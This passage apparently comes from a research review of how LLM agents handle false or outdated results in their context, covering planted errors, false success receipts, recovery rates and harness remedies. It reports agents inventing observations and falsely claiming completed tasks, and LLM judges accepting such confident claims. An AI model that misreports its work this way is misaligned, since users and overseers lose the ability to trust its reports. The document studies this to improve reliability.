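Nam and colleagues reached a less reassuring result in June 2026 from tests of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in their tests on small open models, they repeated a question after up to five planted wrong replies. In another condition, the user suggested the wrong answer.

When the errors were in the model's own earlier replies, accuracy fell by an average of 37% on 43 spatial-reasoning problems and 36% on coding problems. When the user suggested the errors, the average drops were 39% and 45%. The researchers' headline figure, a drop of 38% to 40%, appears to average these two conditions. All three models got worse on the spatial problems. The researchers report that more repetitions did more harm in coding, as with the small models.

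The paper gives a reasoning budget only for Gemini, which could use up to 2,048 tokens and was still affected by its own fabricated results. The paper includes no runs of Gemini with a larger budget or with none, so we can't tell how much the reasoning helped.

We can't use the coding scores to rank the three models, because each model faced different problems. For each model, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems that it had failed on its first attempt. Comparing a clean context with a contaminated one is still fair within a single model.

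A related test gives separate results for each model. The researchers took open-ended questions from real users, inserted one of the model's own replies five times, and sampled 50 new replies. Because these questions have no single right answer, the test measures copying rather than error.

| Model | Reasoning budget listed | Different replies out of 50, clean context | After five copies of one reply |
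|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 48.5 | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 42.4 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 2,048 tokens | 49.4 | 7.9 |

Gemini copied the most here, but in coding it copied less than Sonnet 4.6. After five copies of a correct program, Gemini wrote between 38 and 45 different programs in 50 attempts, while Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program all 50 times on three of the five problems. How much a model copies evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

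Size made no consistent difference among the small open models. After two planted mistakes on graduate-level science questions, the planted option made up 45% of the wrong answers from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 70% of those from the 9-billion version. For Qwen2.5, the share rose from 58% at 3 billion parameters to 67% at 7 billion. For two Llama models, it fell slightly, from 66% at 3 billion to 64% at 8 billion. These are shares of wrong answers only, so a larger model may have a higher share while making fewer mistakes overall.

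The results for Gemini and the Qwen3 reasoning models are compatible, because an old answer is a plausible reply only when the question repeats, and in the running-sum task it doesn't. A user who repeats a question without objecting to the last answer may also seem to want the same answer again. An agent can face both situations. Its next calculation is usually new, like the next word in the running sum, but if it needs the quarter's sales total a second time, its context already contains the answer 48,210.

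### Recovery in agent tasks

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents corrected their own mistakes without outside help. They collected 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites, documents and spreadsheets, and marked 1,403 naturally occurring errors. Two language models drafted the labels, and three researchers checked each one. They counted an error as recovered if the log showed that the agent had removed it or found a valid way around it. Agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or about 52%.

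Three models worked on the same set of desktop tasks. The per-run figures in this table follow from Duan and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Runs | Errors per run | Share of errors recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than its predecessor and recovered from a larger share of them. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share than Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and so left slightly fewer uncorrected. Recovery rate alone therefore doesn't show which model leaves the fewest uncorrected errors. On tasks where all three models made errors, the recovery rate was 43.8% for Sonnet 4.5's predecessor, 64.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5, so the improvement within the Claude family doesn't come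 only from differences in which tasks produced errors.

GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, recovered from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%). This low rate is not evidence that GPT-5 is worse at recovering, because it worked on different tasks in a different harness. Its logs also had no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries impossible to confirm.

When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one recovery took 78 steps. Agents finished the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% where they recovered from some and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Recovery may not explain the whole difference, because harder tasks may also produce errors that are harder to fix.

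Many of these mistakes are visible on the screen. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and later reopened the airline's site. An invented sales total leaves no such sign on the screen, so agents would probably recover from it less often than these rates suggest.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested recovery more directly. The model received the latest tool results and a partly completed plan showing which subtasks depended on which. The plan or the results contained an error, and the model had to diagnose it and write a corrected plan. The 10,626 cases include natural errors and injected ones, such as wrong arguments, missing dependencies and tool calls that timed out. In the easier cases the error came from the previous round, while in the harder ones it had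 spread over several rounds or further errors had occurred.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in reasoning mode, judged most of the criteria and agreed exactly with human graders about 81% of the time. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Recent error | Propagated or multiple errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.0 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 60.5 | 56.6 |
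| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning mode | 68.4 | 66.6 |

Larger models generally scored higher within a family, but the newer Qwen3.5-9B beat the much larger Qwen3-32B by nine points on recent errors. Every model did worse when errors had spread, and larger models didn't reliably have a smaller drop. The drop halved from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, barely changed between the two Qwen3.5 models, and was larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini.

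Reasoning mode added less than half a point to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score, but Guan and colleagues had told every model to write out its reasoning, so this isn't a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning. All the models eventually completed between about 89% and 95% of the tasks, so the scores mostly reflect how efficiently they recovered. Redundant tool calls were the hardest errors to diagnose. They don't cause a visible failure, which makes them more like an invented figure than a timeout is.

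Avoiding errors and recovering from them were also partly separate abilities in programming. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend and reorganize a growing Python program over a series of steps. Tests ran after each step, and a model that failed had one chance to fix its code. How far a model got was only partly correlated with how often it repaired a failure. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models were good at repairs without getting especially far. However, the models learned of failures from the tests, so they did not have to notice errors themselves.

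Reasoning may help by making models better at noticing errors. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models read other agents' logs and looked for the first error. On the longest quarter of the logs, Gemini's performance dropped substantially without reasoning but stayed relatively stable with it. However, finding an error is easier for a reviewer with no other task than for an agent trying to finish a report.

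Reasoning one step at a time may not be enough for an agent to recover from a mistake mid-task. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that reasoned this way rarely recovered from an early wrong choice, even in environments with no randomness. Agents that looked ahead and compared the consequences of several paths recovered consistently.

There is also an argument that recovery could get harder as models improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones lie deeper in the structure of their reasoning, where self-correction works badly. *ARBOR* (2026), which compared the reasoning of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions, found some evidence that fits. Larger models repeated themselves less in most respects and made fewer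 unsupported single-step deductions. But they were no less likely to commit to, or misjudge, a whole line of reasoning, and failures of that type include the ones associated with wrong answers. *ARBOR*'s findings concern reasoning within one answer, so whether they hold for an agent's tool results is an open question.

### Agents misled by calls that used to work

An agent's history can mislead it even when everything in that history was true at the time. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a simulated calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service without announcing it and set a similar task. For example, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". If an agent still used "attendees", the calendar saved an event with nobody invited and returned a genuine receipt, which showed only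 that the service had accepted the call.

When the documentation was complete, agents new to the task succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the kind of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. When the documentation left out what a value meant, outdated experience lowered success from 63% to 23%, while experience with the current version raised it to 100%. With complete documentation, success fell further as agents gained more outdated experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

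The six models are among the most recent in any of these tests. The table shows results for complete documentation, where the agent can see the tool definition.

| Model | Success, no experience | Success, outdated experience | First write used the old form | Read the saved result back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98% | 70% | 80% | 53% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 100% | 25% | 92% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90% | 35% | 61% | 0% |
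| MiniMax-M3 | 92% | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Inkling | 88% | 38% | 64% | 0% |

Qwen3.8-Flash used the old form in 88% of its first writes, so it resisted its outdated history no better than most of the other models. It still succeeded every time because it then read back what the service had saved and corrected it. In the three conditions where the tool definition listed the current fields or values, and the two where a number had changed its meaning, agents that used the old form recovered in 94 of 97 runs when they read the result back and failed in 183 of 184 runs when they didn't.

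Written reasoning did not prevent the mistake. Among agents that produced any text before their first write operation, 69% of those without experience planned to check the documentation, compared with 9% of those with outdated experience. In one GLM run, the agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool definition but used it anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before."

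Agents also did not always recover when they were shown the evidence. When Xu and colleagues made the service return the saved object after every write, overall success rose from 45% to 79%, though MiniMax-M3 reached only 43% while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 98%. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent received a visibly wrong object and did nothing about it.

A tidy planted history may make a model look better at recovering than it is. In the study, agents with outdated experience succeeded 88% of the time when the researchers had written the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, compared with 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. The agents copied the checking step along with the outdated call.

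### Separating size, training and reasoning budget

Few of these comparisons change only one thing. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-32B differ in training as well as size, and the smaller model did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the two may differ in many ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to size. Models of different sizes from the same release make a better comparison, though even these may have been trained differently.

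"Reasoning" also combines several changes. A reasoning model has had reinforcement learning, writes more text before it answers, and often loses that text from its context before the next turn. The Gemma3 models with prompted reasoning differed from the Qwen3 reasoning models in all these ways and belonged to another family, so one can't tell from their different results which change mattered.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) varied reasoning effort within individual models while adding irrelevant text to questions. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points of accuracy. At low, medium and high effort, the change was between −0.6 and +0.2 points. GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b changed by no more than 0.6 points at any setting, so there was little harm for reasoning to prevent. These averages can hide individual answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The added text was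 irrelevant, not false, so the figures don't show how the same models would handle an invented result.

The same approach would work with the running-sum task. An experimenter could take one open model with reasoning that can be switched on and off, and give it healed and error-filled histories under four settings: no reasoning, a small reasoning budget, a large one, and a large one with the earlier reasoning left in the context. The parameters would be identical, so neither size nor training could explain a difference between settings. If the model stopped resisting errors only when its earlier reasoning stayed in the context, removing that text would be the likely cause of its resistance. Testing the effect of reinforcement learning would require comparing versions of the same model from before and after that training.

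Measuring recovery from a false entry about the outside world would require a different setup, in which the agent has a tool it can call again and a state it can inspect. Xu and colleagues used such a setup, as did Pakhomov and colleagues, who gave false receipts to eight models in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps.

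## Testing false success messages against a live environment

Unlike in the running-sum task, an agent doing real work can check its context against actual files and databases, and its actions have effects that remain when someone edits that context.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handled a travel booking by clicking through a website without taking the snapshots that would have shown it the pages. It still wrote "Perfect! I can see the reservation details page". It then created two real Google Calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed". A snapshot might have exposed the mistake before it created the events, but deleting the false sentence afterward would leave both in the calendar.

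The agent invented this observation itself, but a single run can't show what would have happened without it. To find out, an experimenter has to stop an agent mid-task, save its exact context and environment, change one of them, and let a model continue from each version. Pakhomov and colleagues did this in two environments.

### True and false receipts in AppWorld

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email, payments and shopping. According to *ProST* (2025), the apps have 457 callable functions and store their data in 101 database tables. The agent writes Python code to carry out a request. A program then scores the final state of the databases, so an agent that only claims to have finished gets no credit.

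Pakhomov and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 65 kinds of task and stopped it after its first successful request that changed app data, such as creating an email draft. They then either kept the app's success message or replaced it with an error: "The operation did not take effect; no application data was changed." Independently, they either kept the change in the database or undid it. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task for up to 30 steps.

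Each of the four combinations had 260 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs that completed the whole task, along with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Write missing from the database | Write present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt | 28.5% (74 runs), receipt false | 48.8% (127 runs), receipt true |
| Failure receipt | 45.4% (118 runs), receipt true | 38.5% (100 runs), receipt false |

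When the write was missing, a success receipt led to 44 fewer completed tasks than a failure receipt. When the write was present, it led to 27 more. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$\frac{(127-100)-(74-118)}{260} = \frac{71}{260} = 27.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

(Using percentages rounded to whole numbers would give 28.) The 97.5% confidence interval runs from 14 to 42 points, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

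The two combinations with a true receipt had similar success rates, 45.4% and 48.8%. A missing write therefore did little harm when the agent knew about it, presumably because the agent could repeat the request. It did much more harm when the context contained a success message.

An agent that writes "email sent" without sending anything is in nearly the same position as the agents in the top left cell, because its context contains a confirmation but the mailbox contains no email. In the experiment, however, the app produced the success message before the researchers reversed the write, so the message's format and identifiers were correct. The experiment also concerns claims about actions, so it doesn't show how an agent would handle an invented sales total.

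The receipts differed in wording as well as truth. Only the failure message stated that no data had changed, which may account for part of the interaction. Every run also continued in a new Python interpreter, with an instruction to fetch any needed values again. This may have led agents to discover missing writes more often than in an uninterrupted run. A fault in the data collection prevented the preregistered analysis script from running, so Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the analysis. A second, separately written version gave the same results.

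### Eight models and how often they repeated the request

The researchers gave the same saved states to six more models. The table's first two columns of figures show how many percentage points higher or lower the completion rate was after a success receipt than after a failure receipt. The last two show how often the model resent the original request.

| Model | Change, write missing | Change, write present | Interaction | Repeated after false success | Repeated after true success |
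|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −26.2 | +13.1 | 39.2 | 50.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −7.7 | +7.7 | 15.4 | 54.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −43.8 | +16.2 | 60.0 | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | −28.6 | +15.1 | 43.7 | 65.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | −10.0 | +5.4 | 15.4 | 65.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | −14.6 | +9.2 | 23.8 | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o | −41.5 | +18.5 | 60.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
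| GPT-4o mini | +1.5 | +3.1 | 1.5 | 68.3% | 55.6% |

The interaction is clearly positive for six of the eight models at the 97.5% level, and for GPT-5 at the 95% level. GPT-4o mini shows no clear effect. It repeated the request in more than half of its runs regardless of the receipt or the database, so it may not have used the receipt.

These figures don't show which models are most easily misled by false success messages. Sonnet 5, which ran with extended reasoning switched off, completed only 16% to 28% of tasks in any combination, so its completion rate could not fall as far as GPT-5.5's. All the models except GPT-5.5 were also continuing another model's work.

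Pakhomov and colleagues did not report how often agents looked at the database, but repeated requests are an indirect measure of this. An agent has little reason to repeat a request after a success message unless it finds the effect missing, either by looking or by running into an error later. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 together repeated the request in 52.7% of runs when the success receipt was false and in 10.4% when it was true. The state of the database therefore affected what they did, but in nearly half of the runs with a false receipt, they never sent the request again.

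A false failure receipt could lead the agent to repeat an action that had already succeeded. In 40 of the task types, the original request had added a row to a database. When that row was present but the receipt showed failure, Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51.3% of runs, compared with 3.8% when the receipt correctly showed success. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 18.8% and 11.2%. These extra rows represent duplicate drafts, orders or calendar events.

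### Four versions of the same history

In the second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the agent's context but not the environment. They used an environment from *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) in which the agent completes timetables and similar plans by filling the empty slots of a grid, for example with courses. Each slot has 25 candidates and one correct answer. The choices must also satisfy rules for the whole grid, such as a minimum number of credits. The agent can look up candidates and run checks, but a check returns only true or false, so a failed check doesn't show which slot is wrong.

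The researchers took 319 saved states in which an agent had put a wrong value in a slot and the tool had accepted it. They used four versions of each state, all with the wrong value still in the grid. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 each continued from every version for up to 24 steps. Recovery is the share of the next unresolved slots that held the correct value at the end. There were usually three of these slots, and they often included the wrong one.

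| Version | What the model reads | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | The agent's wrong action and its genuine receipt | 50.1% |
| Neutral note | The same, plus a user message with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Truthful note | The same, plus a user message that identifies the mistake, gives the correct value and warns that the grid is still wrong | 65.8% |
| Rewritten action | An action and receipt in which the agent set the correct value, which never happened | 43.7% |

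The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points over a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the error as a correct action lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with leaving the error in place. Both changes showed the model the same correct value.

This result helps show whether the damage comes from copying or from false belief. If the models mainly copied values from their own earlier calls, the rewritten action should have helped, because the value to copy was now right. Instead it did harm, which fits a model that treats the slot as finished and doesn't return to it. That can't explain the whole loss, though, because only 2.3 points came from the rewritten slot and 4.1 came from other slots. Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for the larger part. The hidden error may make a check on the whole grid keep failing, leading the model to change slots that were right, but they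 did not test this.

Most of the note's benefit came from the correct value it contained. In a separate set of runs, a note with only that value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the wrong action without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

The comparison also has confounds. The truthful note came from the user, while the rewritten action appeared to be the agent's own, and models may pay more attention to corrections from a user. The study didn't test a truthful edit to the agent's own action or a false note from the user, which would have separated the effect of truthfulness from the effect of the source. The step limit also cut off 71% of runs, but it probably didn't create the gap between the two edits, which was already 26 points after six steps and later narrowed to 22.

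In another set of runs, the researchers also corrected the grid in some cases, to test the same question as in AppWorld. Rewriting the action lowered recovery by 5.5 points when the grid was still wrong and by 1.6 points when it was right, though the second change was too small to distinguish from zero. The 3.9-point difference is in the same direction as in AppWorld but much smaller, and it was clear only for Sonnet 5.

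The rewritten action and its receipt are fabricated in that no tool produced them. They resemble an agent's claim to have fixed the budget file when it never touched the file. However, the researchers supplied the correct value, whereas an agent that invents a correction may well get the value wrong too.

### Disagreements that arise without an experimenter

The saved states came from a larger set of 1,350 ordinary runs. Agents declared the task done in 1,074 of them, and in 393 of those (37%) the grid held a wrong value for which the tool had returned a genuine receipt. The receipt confirmed only that the tool had stored the value, but the agent apparently treated this as enough. These are the agent's own wrong answers rather than fabricated observations, but they show how a genuine receipt can make an error look correct.

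The apps in AppWorld did not produce false success messages on their own. In the original runs, all 72 writes reported as successful had changed the database correctly, so the researchers had to create cases where the message did not match the database.

However, agents do produce false success messages of their own. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the final state of the database. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, agents claimed success in 45% and 47% of their failed runs. The share was only 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated user could check the result. In AppWorld, older models such as GPT-4o reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a usable status report. This figure excludes two agent designs that always reported success.

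These claims are much closer to real fabrications than the planted receipts are. But they come at the end of a run, so they can't influence later steps in it. They matter more when a person, another agent or a later session acts on them.

### When the contrary evidence is already in view

In AppWorld, a model had to check the environment to discover that a write was missing. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the evidence is already in the input. It studied decision models, which choose among listed options in a single pass without writing any reasoning. Some agents use these cheap models to decide whether to stop, continue or buy.

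The input contained a false record that the last step had worked and an observation showing that it hadn't. For instance, the record might be that the agent had turned on Wi-Fi, while the phone's settings screen showed it as off. Across three environments, the four models still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, where the observation was "Nothing happens," they moved on in 80% to 97% of cases.

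The researchers wrote those false records from templates. In a follow-up, they had another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, summarize 200 failed steps on a phone. It had descriptions of the screen before and after each step, yet 78 of its summaries (39%) reported success. Three decision models declared the task done in 77%, 94% and 80% of cases after reading these false summaries, compared with 26%, 48% and 27% after reading honest ones.

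This is closer to an agent's own fabrication than any of the planted receipts, because a model wrote the false statement unprompted and other models then acted on it. The steps were designed to fail, so the 39% doesn't estimate how often agents write false summaries in real use. The decision models were also small and had no chance to reason or look again.

The models' internal activity contained evidence of failure that their decisions didn't fully reflect. On the phone tasks, a simple classifier that read this activity separated failed steps from successful ones better than the models' own decisions did. The classifier scored between 0.77 and 0.80 and the decisions between 0.63 and 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers transferred internal activity between matched cases, most of the observation's influence was present in the middle layers, and the record's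 influence grew in the last ones. In naturally occurring failures of agent teams, agents also often had contradicting evidence in their input and didn't act on it.

### One wrong argument in the first call

Gurram planted an error in the first tool call rather than in a receipt, by swapping an argument such as London for Manchester. The experiment compared 1,085 pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, one with the swap and one without. The final result was wrong in 52.4% of the normal runs and 74.5% of the runs with a swap, a rise of 22.0 points when calculated before rounding.

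This average includes many runs in which the swap could have no effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no working tool call in 165 of its 175 runs with a swap, so its error rate hardly changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%. The model was nearly always wrong even without the swap, so this small change doesn't show robustness. For five of the seven models, error rates rose by 25 to 36 percentage points. In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran and no call failed, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This larger increase is only descriptive, because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the swap.

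A program scored each run by comparing it with the correct tool calls and values. It counted a run as wrong if the agent never made the correct call, even if the answer was right. This rule can explain only a small part of the effect, because of the 157 tasks that went from right to wrong without a correct call, at least 135 also ended with an answer that the correct result didn't support.

Language models acting as judges missed most of the extra errors caused by the swap. When three of them voted on the same pairs, the estimated effect was 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They saw each answer beside a description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which gave no temperature to check it against. They marked about two thirds of answers wrong with or without the swap, so the extra errors barely changed their totals.

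A judge with the right data might do better, but a fuller description of the task may not be enough. Advani gave judges the complete task specification for the customer service runs, and they were still poor at separating false claims of success from true ones. The best judge scored 0.65, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. An investigator measuring the effect of an invented result should therefore compare the final answer with the database or the tool outputs rather than ask another model whether it looks right.

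Gurram's planted error is less like an invented result than a false receipt is, because the planted error came from a real tool. An invented weather report would have no tool call behind it. In both cases, the agent has to make a new call to get the right value.

Agents also carry forward wrong results that nobody planted. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,229 runs by agents that analyze satellite and aerial images. The agents did not invent the errors, which came from real tools that finished normally but returned a wrong measurement. In one case, a tool asked to measure small vehicles included a swimming pool and returned 507 square meters instead of about 34. Depending on the benchmark, 23% to 41% of the tasks that relied on tool results contained such an error. In 82% to 93% of those tasks, the agent adopted the error and gave a wrong final answer consistent with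 it.

### Outdated and missing observations

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on ALFWorld tasks and changed a single observation without changing the environment. About a quarter of the way through a run, the harness gave the model an observation from one or two actions earlier, or a message that the observation was unavailable.

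On 75 tasks, the model succeeded 81% of the time when every observation was correct. Success fell to 72% with a missing observation, 68% with one from one action earlier, and 60% with one from two actions earlier. The difference between 72% and 68% is only three tasks, but the model failed nine more tasks with the oldest observation than with the missing one. This suggests that a plausible wrong observation can do more harm than an obvious gap. The contrast that Kaynar and colleagues found between partial replies and denials of access is consistent with this. A DeepSeek reasoning model also showed that contrast, fabricating in 25% of runs after partial replies and in none after denials of access.

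Like a fabricated observation, the outdated text sits where the environment's reply belongs, though the environment did not return it at that step. But it had been true one or two actions earlier, and the next genuine observation could correct it, whereas an invented sales total was never true.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether looking again helps. From the same point in a run, they let one copy of the agent continue and made another look at its surroundings first. Among 106 tasks with an outdated observation, looking immediately turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. With correct observations, it turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. Neither average effect was clearly different from zero. A small predictor trained to choose when to look did better, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 other runs.

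Looking at the environment again helped even when the model couldn't see the result. In another test, on 67 tasks, a look four actions after the outdated observation raised success by 13.4 percentage points. When the harness carried out the same look but hid the result from the model, success still rose by 10.5 points, and eight of the ten tasks rescued by a full look were also rescued this way. Telling the model to reconsider its plan without looking had almost no effect. It is unclear from the paper why the hidden look helped. The extra turn in the context may have been enough to make the model abandon a failing approach, so improvement after a check doesn't prove that the agent used what the check showed.

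## Repairing a run that contains a false result

A full repair corrects both the text the agent reads next and any changes it has already made to files, databases and inboxes. Most published remedies correct only the text. Researchers have tested them mainly on failed tool calls and planted wrong answers, so applying them to results the agent invented requires some extrapolation.

### Shortening the context

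One simple remedy is to stop showing the model its old mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3-12B on the running-sum task, using a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns in the model's context. The smaller the window, the longer the model kept an accurate sum.

A fixed window suits this task unusually well because each answer depends only on the last sum and the new word's value. Sinha and colleagues note that it works only for tasks like this. Even here, the window only makes new mistakes less likely and doesn't correct earlier ones. If the sum at turn 99 is ten too high, that error carries into later sums.

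The sales agent would do worse. Suppose its harness kept only the user's request and the last two steps. When the agent drafted the report at step 5, it would still see 48,210 in the growth calculation from step 3. But it would no longer see step 2, where the query's missing output is the only sign that the number is false.

### Asking the agent to check itself

Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous sum at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved only until the checks filled their context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved.

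The check is itself a long task. A model that recomputes the running total from the start at each of 100 turns performs 5,050 additions instead of 100, and it can make a mistake in any of them.

A self-check also needs access to the right information, and the sales agent has no correct total. If told to check its arithmetic, it would correctly find that 14.8% follows from 48,210 and 42,000. A more useful instruction would be to find the tool output that contains 48,210, or to run the query again.

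Outside feedback helps, but mostly on the first attempt. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested how well GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired faulty programs over up to ten attempts. The first attempt produced 53% of the total improvement. Showing the models the full history of their attempts did not raise the recovery rate, and lowered it by 7.5 percentage points on one of the harder problem sets.

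### Deleting the failed step and trying again

Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry and calls this "always beneficial". By Yang's formula, clean retries would have let the coding agent Verdent solve 21% more issues within three attempts. But the advice follows directly from the assumption that each clean retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, regardless of how that attempt went.

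Gumaan tested deletion and found it the worst option for repetition. Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 24 office tasks for up to six steps each, and the harness deleted every failed call and its error message. The share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one rose from 31% to 80%. That is close to the maximum because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. For example, a run with one failure followed by four copies of it gives 80%.

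A failed call usually changes nothing in the environment, so once the harness has deleted the call from the text as well, the agent is back where it was before the call. Gumaan used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, so the model writes the same call again when given the same input. Under these conditions, the chance of success stays at $p_0$ however many clean attempts the agent makes.

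Sampling can break the loop. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Treating a whole call as one choice, for simplicity, the chance of call $a$ becomes

$$P_\tau(a) = \frac{P(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b P(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that in the clean context the model assigns a probability of 80% to the failing call and 20% to the correct one. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 49% chance of trying the correct call at least once in three clean retries. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 94% and 6%, and the chance falls to 17%. At 0 (greedy decoding), the agent never tries the correct call. So sampling helps only if the model already assigns the correct call a reasonable probability.

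*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) measured clean, sampled retries with a much larger model. Qwen3.6-27B answered 38.8% of 165 GAIA questions correctly on its first attempt. Counting a question as solved if any of three separate attempts was right raised the score by 10.9 points, to 49.7%. If the attempts had been independent and the questions equally hard, the score would have reached 77%. Clean retries helped, but by much less than Yang's assumption implies, probably because many of the questions were beyond the model. A user would also still have to work out which of the three answers was right.

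It is unclear how far larger models escape the loop. Within each model family that Gumaan tested, the larger model was less inclined to repeat a failed call that was still in its context. Extending the trend suggests that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranged from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time was left out, and Gumaan argues against relying on it. The three models tested in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* were much larger, but they still repeated themselves. When they never managed to repair a program, they had written the same wrong program ten times in a row in about 38% of cases if they saw only a critique, and in about 49% if they saw the full history. These percentages cover only the failures, though, and a model that can't solve a problem may have nothing better to write.

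Deleting step 2 would return the sales agent to the context in which it wrote a query and a made-up result in one output. With greedy decoding and the same harness, it would write 48,210 again. So the developer also has to change something, for instance by making the harness stop the model as soon as it has written the query.

### Other ways to record a failed call

Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure has to differ from the context before it, and that the difference must not be the failed call itself. Three other remedies try to prevent the repeat without deleting the failure:

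- The harness replaces the failed call with a short description, such as a note that the first attempt to create an event failed because an argument was badly formatted.
- The harness leaves the call in the context but bans it at the decoder, the software that picks each token. When the model has written all but the last token of a banned call, the decoder makes that token impossible. Blocking the first token would also block the corrected call, which often begins the same way.
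- The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a call that has failed.

| What the harness does | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Deletes both | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Adds "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Describes the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Bans the failed call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
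| Describes the failure and bans the call | 33% | 7% | 4% |

With 24 tasks, a difference of eight points is two tasks. The ban clearly reduced repetition, and the description probably did too. In Gumaan's separate probability measurements on six models, the description removed 76% of the effect that makes a recorded failure more likely to recur. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as a full diagnosis, so the benefit came from leaving out the text of the failed attempt, not from explaining the failure.

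Neither remedy raised the number of tasks solved. In one run under the ban, the model kept its faulty file-writing call but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so each call counted as new but was still wrong. The description's weakness is that the model may need to see what it wrote to correct a mistake in a particular value.

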